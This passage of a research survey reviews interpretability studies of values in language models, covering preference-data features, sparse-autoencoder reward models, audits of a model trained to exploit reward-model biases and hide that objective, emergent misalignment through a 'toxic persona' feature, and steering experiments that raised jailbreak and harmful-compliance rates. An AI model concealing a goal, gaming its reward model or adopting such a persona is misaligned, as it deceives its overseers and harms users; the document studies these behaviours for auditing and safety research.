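They then trained a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder on these differences. A feature in this kind of dictionary is a way two answers tend to differ, such as one using emojis and the other not. Each dictionary has only 32 features, with about four active on a given pair, because larger dictionaries gave more repetitive features.

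GPT-5 labelled the features, and the team kept only those whose labels allowed a smaller model to predict their values on new pairs significantly better than chance. They then estimated how each feature affects the chance that people prefer answer A:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, measured in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns any number into a probability. If α = 0, β = 0.4 and the answers are equally long, a pair with z = 1 has a probability of σ(0.4), or about 60%. The formula includes length because people often prefer longer answers, so a feature of long answers could otherwise seem to be preferred independently of length.

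The team applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings probably carry little information about correctness. The table shows some of the preferences they found, measured as changes in how often an answer wins.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
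|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The first two rows conflict. HH-RLHF would train a model to refuse harmful requests, while LMArena would train it to comply, since most of the refusals that lost there were correct responses to toxic requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and what the model learns may then depend more on the proportions of the mixture than on any decision about what it should value.

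A dataset can also reveal preferences only about qualities that vary among its answers. If no pair of answers differs in fairness, the comparisons can't show whether people want fairness. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

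The sustainability result shows that a preference in the data need not reflect a value the annotators hold. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were probably penalising digressions, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

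These features capture much, but not all, of what drives people's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In Community Alignment, some annotators had explained their choices in writing. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, while at least one of four random inactive features matched it in 33%. The method finds correlations, so it can't establish why people chose an answer. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a pattern from the data whether or not the pattern caused anyone's choice.

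To test whether the findings were useful, the researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the modified dataset. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Scores in other areas did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the feature had identified the harmful pairs, but the change did not make the reward model safe, since most reward models on the public leaderboard score above 80% on the same questions.

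### A reward model built from features

Cleaning the data changes what a reward model learns, but its scores remain hard to explain. An ordinary reward model is a language model with a final step that produces a score, r, instead of a next token. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is small when the answer that people chose scores much higher than the one they rejected. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of features:

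r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is the strength of feature i on the last token of the answer, and w_i is its weight. They first trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model, using only final tokens so that the features would describe whole passages and not single words. They then removed all the later layers, froze the encoder, and trained the earlier layers and the weights w_i on about 80,000 comparisons.

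Suppose a SARM with two active features scores two replies from the sales assistant. The weights are 0.5 for "disclosure" and 0.3 for "enthusiasm".

| Reply | Disclosure | Enthusiasm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the battery fault | 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Denies any fault | 0 | 4 | 0 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |

The honest reply scores only slightly higher, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer it with a probability of σ(0.1), or 52%. A developer could see from the table that enthusiasm nearly outweighs disclosure, and raise the weight for disclosure to 1. The honest reply would then score 2.3, the other would stay at 1.2, and the predicted probability would rise to σ(1.1), or 75%.

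Because the score is a plain sum, each feature's contribution is exact, unlike the attribution estimates researchers use on ordinary language models. But the sum does not show why a feature was active, because that depends on all the layers below it.

The signs of the published weights fit the labels. A feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. But one of the three example texts for "ethical considerations" is a polite closing line inviting further questions, so the weight may partly reward politeness. A feature for calculations and programming has a higher weight, +0.00080, although it describes a topic rather than a value. This weight may matter less than its size suggests, because training compares answers to the same prompt, and a feature equally active on both answers doesn't affect which one scores higher.

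SARM performs well on RewardBench 2, at least in its largest version. The table compares it with two variants and with other reward models.

| Reward model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| Same, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| Same, random encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| SARM-3B | 64.2 | 87.3 |

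SARM-4B had the highest overall score of the models compared, so making the score readable need not make it worse. However, the two smaller SARMs scored below every other model tested. The random encoder replaces the learned features with arbitrary combinations of the activation's numbers, yet the score drops by only about five points, probably because training adapts the layers below to whatever encoder is above them. The same adaptation could change what the learned features respond to. Zhang and colleagues labelled the features after this training, which reduces this problem, but a good benchmark score is not evidence that the labels are right.

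To test whether they could edit the model's preferences, researchers found the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores for the safe answers to safety questions rose, and scores for everything else hardly changed. Changing a weight cannot affect answers on which the feature is inactive, so the second result mainly shows that the feature is seldom active elsewhere. The comparison group also mixed unsafe answers with answers to all the non-safety questions, so a rise in scores for the unsafe answers could go unnoticed.

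SARM has to be trained from scratch, but researchers can also study an existing reward model. *SAFER* (2025) trained an autoencoder on a reward model's activations for preferred and rejected answers, and kept the features rated most relevant to safety. It then tested these features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. Like the LMArena experiment, this mainly tests whether the features can pick out important preference pairs. It is weaker evidence about how the original reward model computes its scores.

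*SparseRM* (2025) built a small preference model on features from Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary assistant model. For a truthfulness test, the paper lists four of the ten most important features as directly related to judging whether statements are correct. One responds to untrue remarks, which fits that description. The others respond to disagreement, to joking and pranks, and to concluding statements. These three could separate true from false answers in one dataset by how the answers are phrased, so they don't establish that the model has an internal judgment of truth.

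### An audit of a hidden objective

Even if we fully understood a reward model, we would not know what the language model learned from it. Because helpful answers score well, the language model might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to pursue high scores. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores and then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

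*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first read invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unusually styled variable names in Python code. The team then trained the model on answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behaviour and to make the model hide its objective. They left five biases out of this second stage, so the model had read about them but was never rewarded for exploiting them.

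As training went on, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. One of them was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model began to add such verses. Memorising a list of rewarded habits would not explain this, which suggests that the model had learned something more general, such as satisfying any preference it associates with reward models.

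Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

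Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, summarise how one team quickly found the model's objective. The team prompted the model to behave in potentially concerning ways, noted which features were active, and looked up the training documents that activated the same features. This led them to the documents about reward models, which explained the objective. The features worked as an index, linking an odd answer to the relevant text among a huge number of documents.

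It is harder to judge whether the features were necessary. The fourth team, unlike the others, had access to neither the model's internals nor its data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions. The objective could also be found without features. One method was to have the model continue a text that described an assistant's strange behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and began to explain the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues, citing the original study, report that 11.4% of these continuations revealed information about the biases. At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 91% chance of revealing it at least once. However, an auditor would first have to notice the strange behaviour.

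Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to the agents' success. The developers had used this audit to improve the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on a new case.

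Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found sparse autoencoders less helpful on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia or a habit of flattering users, and to deny having it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little with any type of model. The best tool, which automatically generated many opening texts for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58%.

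The features helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. With three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent never worked out what to test.

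The two results may differ because the auditors had different tools. The autoencoder in the original audit had been trained partly on the invented documents, and auditors could look up which documents activated a feature. In *AuditBench*, the agent saw only a filtered list of features that were active on 50 general prompts, and those features came from a dictionary made for the original Llama. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same list.

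In the open replication of the original audit, which also used Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested such a ready-made dictionary on the hidden objective itself. They listed the 20 features with the most total activity at the start of the model's replies. One was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, giving unnecessary decimals or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. But in the original Llama, this feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical topics, so an auditor who relied on its label would probably have ignored it. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone who didn't.

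### How the objective affects the answers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model from the original audit uses features related to its objective when producing its answers. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of several layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token.

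One feature represented the biases of reward models. In ordinary documents, it was active almost exclusively on texts about the invented study. But it was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as an exchange between a human and an assistant, whatever their topic. When the researchers removed that formatting and kept the words, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features showed the same pattern, although one was active on only 19 of the 100 conversations. Training had apparently made the biases part of how the model represents its own role as an assistant.

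The researchers then suppressed these features in three situations:

- **Poems.** After writing a one-line poem, the model often added a second rhyme about having written it. Suppression lowered the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- **Law schools.** After listing top law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these to 6% and 0%.
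- **Soup.** Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, and features for ordinary cooking contributed more. Pushing the bias features in the negative direction still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The model had never been trained to add verses about its poems or to mention the emergency services, and it depended heavily on the general features when it did so. It had been trained directly to recommend chocolate, and this had also become a habit that any cooking question could trigger. Removing the objective could leave such habits in place.

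This is stronger evidence for a motivating value than the questionnaire studies provide, because the same small group of features influenced the model's behavior in unrelated situations, including some outside its training. The case is still incomplete. The researchers present three examples in which their method worked, and the figures would be more informative if compared with the effect of suppressing unrelated features that are equally active. Also, since the main feature is active in every conversation, it may have come to represent the assistant's role in general, and suppressing it could remove much of what the later training taught, good and bad. Checking whether the model stays helpful and honest under suppression would help show whether the feature represents a motivating value or this general role.

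### Planted and unplanned objectives

Researchers plant objectives in models so that they know the right answer and can tell whether an audit succeeded. Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think so. The team compared the activations of 33 models before and after each was trained further for one narrow purpose. The differences revealed what the training had been about, even on unrelated text. The team concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training uses varied data with many aims and should leave weaker, more scattered traces. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting an objective.

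The original audit had another advantage that a real one would lack. Its training data included documents that explicitly described the biases. The autoencoder had learned from those documents, and one team's search led to them. If a model came to pursue high scores by accident, there might be no such document, and the evidence would be spread over thousands of comparisons in which a slightly worse answer won.

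Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues defend planted objectives by arguing that exploiting a reward model's errors is a realistic danger, because it already contributes to flattery in commercial models. They add that the planted objective extends to biases the model was never trained to exploit, and that it survives determined questioning. Their own replication, in a Llama model, supports the claim about untrained biases less well than the original does. When a prompt described a new bias, the Llama model was only slightly more inclined to follow it if the prompt attributed the bias to a reward model rather than to someone else, such as a mathematician. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but reports that its agents also found notable behaviours in real models when it audited Claude 4.

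*AuditBench* tests this more directly because it planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training in concealment, and in 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stricter training. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than it did by only chatting with the model. If a tool works on one planted version of a behaviour but not another, its success on a planted objective is weak evidence that it would find an unplanned one.

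Features can still be relevant to problems that nobody planted directly. For example, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) links a single feature to broad misbehaviour in models trained only on wrong answers in a narrow area. A useful next experiment would be to plant an objective through comparisons alone, with no training document that mentions it, and have auditors look for its effects. LMArena's votes against refusals would be suitable, because Movva and colleagues have already identified the preference and the comparison pairs that reflect it.

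## Whose values do the features represent?

A dictionary might contain a feature that is active on texts about cruelty. The feature may be equally active when a novelist quotes a torturer, a user describes a violent parent, or an assistant mocks someone who asked it for help, because recognising cruelty helps a model predict the next token whoever is cruel. Its activation strength is a single number, which cannot also indicate who is cruel or who approves. A high value could mean that the assistant is about to write something cruel or object to it.

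To separate these cases, researchers have to vary who makes or endorses a remark while keeping its wording the same. They could attribute a cruel remark to the assistant, the user and a character in a story, and have each of them endorse or condemn it. A feature for the assistant's own cruelty should be active only when the assistant makes or endorses the remark. Checking that the feature is active during the assistant's turn is not enough, since the assistant may be describing somebody else's cruelty.

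The assistant is also only one of the personas a model can adopt, and a prompt or further training can bring out another with different values.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examines an effect that earlier researchers had found in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code, and it then expressed malicious views on subjects unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

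Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and gave each copy the same 44 test prompts. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

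The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it cannot depend on the loss of that training. It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer and carries much less information than a written example, so this result suggests that the model already represented something like a malicious character and needed little new information to shift towards it. Some of the rewarded models mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a role from a well-known jailbreak.

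### Finding the toxic persona

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model. They used this one dictionary to read the assistant version before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed down the features in stages:

1. Average each feature's activation over the test prompts, rank the features by how much fine-tuning on wrong answers increased it, and keep the top 1,000.
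2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
3. Adjust the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the largest effects.

The team named the feature with the largest effect "toxic persona". It had placed tenth in the first ranking. When they steered the original GPT-4o with this feature and offered the model one wish, it produced a wish for unlimited control over people's lives. Steering the fine-tuned copies in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

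Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, some of them loosely. They make it harder to infer values from advice, because a sarcastic speaker recommends a reckless scheme to mock it, while a villain who recommends the same scheme means it. Steering with the toxic-persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

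A further experiment suggests why training on wrong answers would strengthen the toxic persona. Steering the original model with this feature lowered its loss on all the datasets of wrong advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training adjusts weights rather than activations, but Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a small change in the weights can add the same vector to every activation. If that vector is a multiple of a persona direction, this is identical to steering. Strengthening an existing character may therefore be an easier way to fit the training data than learning a separate rule about cars.

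### What the feature responds to

In web text, the toxic-persona feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. One passage quotes wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. Another comes from an article about a mock award for sexist remarks, and the feature was strongly active on it even though the article plainly disapproves of the remarks.

In chatbot conversations, the feature was most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. The team also compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary ones. A jailbreak that told the model to become a transgressive character had a higher peak activation than an ordinary prompt about 96% of the time, and a higher one than another kind of jailbreak about 93% of the time.

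Wang and colleagues interpret the feature as representing a simulated character with consistent traits. The comparison of jailbreaks supports this, but the character may be a quoted airman, an offensive author or the assistant. The steering results tie the feature to what the assistant writes, but the researchers added its direction at every token, including the user's, so the steered model may have represented everyone in the conversation as toxic. Steering only on the assistant's tokens would better test whether the feature represents the assistant's character.

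The misalignment was easy to reverse. The team retrained a copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code, using 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and even correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After the health advice, however, the toxic-persona feature remained more active than in the original model. Even with longer retraining, the copy retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had mostly suppressed the toxic persona but only partly removed the habit of writing insecure code.

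Similar features appear in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, so the malicious values apparently come from characters in human writing.

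A direction found by examining misaligned models may describe the result of the training rather than its cause. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their dictionary came from the base model, but they still used misaligned models to select the features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing them with random directions.

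Harmful training might damage a model's ability to keep personas distinct, as well as favouring a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by combining the harmful training with a second objective that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires as different personas. If the assistant still became malicious while the other personas stayed distinct, a shift from one persona to another would be enough to explain emergent misalignment.

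### Preferences that change with the persona

The toxic-persona feature helps to select a character, but it does not reveal how that character's preferences are represented. Gilg and colleagues studied this with linear probes. They gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included coding problems, stories and harmful requests, and had it choose one task from each pair to complete. They summarised the choices with a standard model from psychology, in which each task i has a utility μ_i and an uncertainty σ_i:

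P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If one task's utility is 1 higher than another's and both uncertainties are 0.7, the model should choose the higher-utility task about 84% of the time. Fitting finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

The team then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in a larger model, Qwen3.5 122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of training. A probe that used embeddings from a separate text model did worse, so the subject of a task does not fully explain its score.

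All this training data came from the default assistant. The team then prompted Gemma to be "Damien Kross", a man who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They inserted ready-made answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 matching harmless ones, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each answer. The table shows the average score for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones.

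| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful answers higher. The probe on text embeddings did not reverse, even though its input included the same persona prompt, so the wording of the conversation probably does not fully explain the reversal. However, in Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in either model, the gap between the scores shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

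The probe also predicted some of the evil persona's own choices. That persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's but at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. This is evidence that the two personas share part of a representation of preference, though a small part, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The same pattern held across seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker. In all 42 pairings, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did.

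To test whether the direction affects choices, the team added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma chose a task 1% of the time when steered most strongly against it and 99% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Across the six other personas, the average range was about 5% to 95%. Steering also made the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which its prompt told it to despise. This suggests that the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

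The effects of steering throughout a conversation depended on the persona. Steering made the evil persona more evil but did not make the default assistant measurably more evil. However, it raised the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A vector that represents "preferred" can evidently make a task attractive without making it good. The vector may also partly represent agreement, like the Valence-Assent Axis, because the probe separated true statements from false ones, and in Gemma a prompt to lie reversed this separation too.

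The results are weaker outside prompted personas in Gemma. The same kind of steering did not work in Qwen. When the team fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the default assistant's. A persona trained into the weights may therefore represent its preferences differently from a prompted one. In a small Llama model, however, the probe predicted some of the preferences of a version trained to be misaligned, with a correlation of 0.25.

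### What a sparse autoencoder would add

A probe gives one score and does not reveal what the score is made of. A sparse autoencoder could break it down. Since an activation h is roughly the sum of its active features' directions, the probe's score is roughly

w·h + b ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + constant

Each term is one feature's contribution. Suppose a harmful request scores 2 under the evil persona. If the score comes from a single feature for preferred options, which also contributes when the default assistant likes a poem, the personas share an evaluative representation. If it comes instead from a feature for enjoying pain, which is never active under the default assistant, the probe has combined separate representations that happen to point in similar directions.

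The researchers would then have to ablate these features one at a time, under each persona, to see which affect the choices. They would also need conversations in which the user or a fictional character wants something the assistant does not, because Gilg and colleagues varied the persona but not the other parties. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries make such a study feasible.

### Default values and instructed values

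The unprompted and prompted vectors that Han and colleagues built for each of Schwartz's values also let us compare a default character with an assigned one. The two vectors for each value pointed partly in the same direction at every layer. The shared parts of the ten pairs formed an arrangement that resembles Schwartz's circle, but the parts that differed did not. The model therefore seems to use the same value concepts whether it expresses a value by default or on instruction.

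The difference between the two vectors was similar across all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along the average difference made the model express a value more strongly when the prompt told it to hold that value, and less strongly when the prompt told it not to. The average difference thus captures the general instruction-following already seen in the prompted vectors. Steering along it also led to jailbreak success rates of up to 98% in tests with nine attempts per request.

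Han and colleagues call the unprompted values "intrinsic", meaning inherent in the model. But removing the instruction leaves the default assistant in place, so they are comparing the assistant's usual values with assigned ones. To find values that belong to the network itself, researchers would need to look at text in which the assistant is not speaking.

### Whose emotion?

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raise the same problem. Sofroniew and colleagues built them from stories about characters, so the vectors' response to the Tylenol dose could have reflected the user's fear, the assistant's concern for the user, or the tone of a suitable reply. The researchers' preference experiment connects the vectors more closely to the assistant, because steering changed which activities it said it would choose. This does not settle whose emotion the vectors represent, since another person's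 distress can also change what the assistant chooses.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique based on research into biological emotions, accepts that the representations track how positive or negative a conversation is and that they influence the output. It objects that, unlike emotions in animals, Claude's representations do not also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. This objection is separate from the question of whose reactions the representations track. Researchers could test that question with conversations in which the user and the assistant should react in opposite ways, such as one where a delighted user describes a successful fraud. If activity along the "blissful" vector rose with the user's delight while the assistant objected to the fraud, the vector would be a poor measure of the assistant's own attitude.

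### A selected character or the network beneath it?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general account of where an assistant's values come from. On this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% probability to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful character would write insecure code 1% of the time without being asked, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious character is

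(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two such answers, it is about 96%. But if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the answer is only weak evidence of which one is writing. This fits the experimental finding that models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned when the prompts request it.

*The Assistant Axis*, a study of personas in three open models, provides other evidence. According to Beckmann and Butlin, researchers had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations in each role. These averages varied most along a direction running from roles such as teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to ghosts and demons. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. *The Assistant Axis* concludes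 that later training moves a model towards one region of the space of personas but only loosely ties it there.

The opposing view is that the network has its own preferences and only plays the assistant. Marks and colleagues report one result that seems to favour this view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. In one example, heads meant the task it likes, and the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, but the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability. The assistant's preferences thus affected the user's text. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network simulates.

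Something outside any persona could also pursue a goal by choosing between personas. Suppose developers train a model that knows about the 2024 Olympics to say it doesn't. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be telling the truth, so a feature for lying might stay inactive even though the system as a whole conceals information. An audit of only the active persona's values would miss this concealment.

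Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of the assistant's preferences beneath the other personas but found none. Their probes' errors leaned towards the persona each probe was trained on. Once the researchers accounted for this, the errors resembled the assistant's preferences no more than those of several other personas. This is evidence against the assistant's preferences underlying every persona, but it does not rule out values in the network as a whole. The analysis would count a preference shared by every persona as each persona's own, and it could not detect a goal that never affects the choice between tasks.

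The persona account currently explains more of the evidence, including why training a model on wrong advice about cars makes it act like a villain and why a little training on good advice reverses this. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the account may look stronger than it is, because features learned from human writing are probably easier to interpret than features that arise in later training. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later-trained model, but this doesn't show how important those features are. Marks and colleagues also expect that much longer reinforcement learning would give a network more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from any character.

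The coin-flip test would be a good way to look for such goals. Researchers could find the features that favour the preferred outcome in the user's message, ablate them, and check whether the assistant's own choices also change. They could then repeat the test under an evil persona. If the same features still favoured the default assistant's preferred task, the preference would be hard to attribute to whichever character was speaking.

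## Does changing a value feature change what the model does?

A feature can match its label on thousands of texts and still have no influence on what the model does. To test this, researchers change the feature while the model runs and compare the result with the unchanged model. The findings depend on how they change the feature, by how much, and what they compare the result with.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

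The simplest intervention is to steer with the feature's decoder direction d_i, which pushes every token's activation by the same amount, whether or not the feature was active there. Clamping instead sets the feature's strength to a chosen number c. The researcher encodes the activation, replaces f_i with c, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error so that whatever the autoencoder missed stays in place. Since the decoder only adds up directions, this reduces to

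h' = h + (c − f_i)d_i

When a feature is clamped, the size of the change depends on how strong the feature already was at each token. Clamping it at 5 adds 5 where it was inactive and 2 where its strength was 3, but subtracts 3 where its strength was 8. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used plain addition to avoid such reversals.

Ablating a feature means clamping it at zero, so h' = h − f_i d_i. This changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. It is also milder than removing everything along the direction d_i. If the projection of h onto d_i is 2.6 and the feature's strength is 2, ablation leaves a projection of 0.6, which comes from other parts of the activation that overlap with d_i.

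A sensible steering strength depends on how long the activations are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in a small Qwen3 model, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the layers they steered. Adding a vector of length 10 is therefore a substantial change in Llama and a negligible one in Qwen. The choice of layer also matters because later layers can amplify or cancel an early change, while a change near the end of the model may alter the next word without affecting the processing that led to it.

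Steering strongly enough in any direction will change the output, so researchers also need to steer with random directions of the same length and check whether the feature's direction causes a different kind of change. At one steering strength in the Qwen model, random directions made the vocabulary of the answers about a third less varied than normal.

### A usable range

In an early test in 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether feature steering could change a model's social biases. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary of the results, the model's abilities declined when the steering strength was outside a "sweet spot". Steering also had off-target effects, and the effect of steering a feature did not always match the texts that activated it.

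These findings affect how we should interpret a change in a bias score. Outside the usable range, a model that can no longer process the questions correctly might answer at random, and random answers can look unbiased. Off-target effects raise doubts about the feature's label. If strengthening a feature for gender bias also changed answers about age, for example, the feature might represent stereotypes in general, or a tendency to guess.

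### AxBench and its rebuttal

Feature steering also has to compete with simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several of them on the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. The model then answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answers. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

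score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" until the answer is useless.

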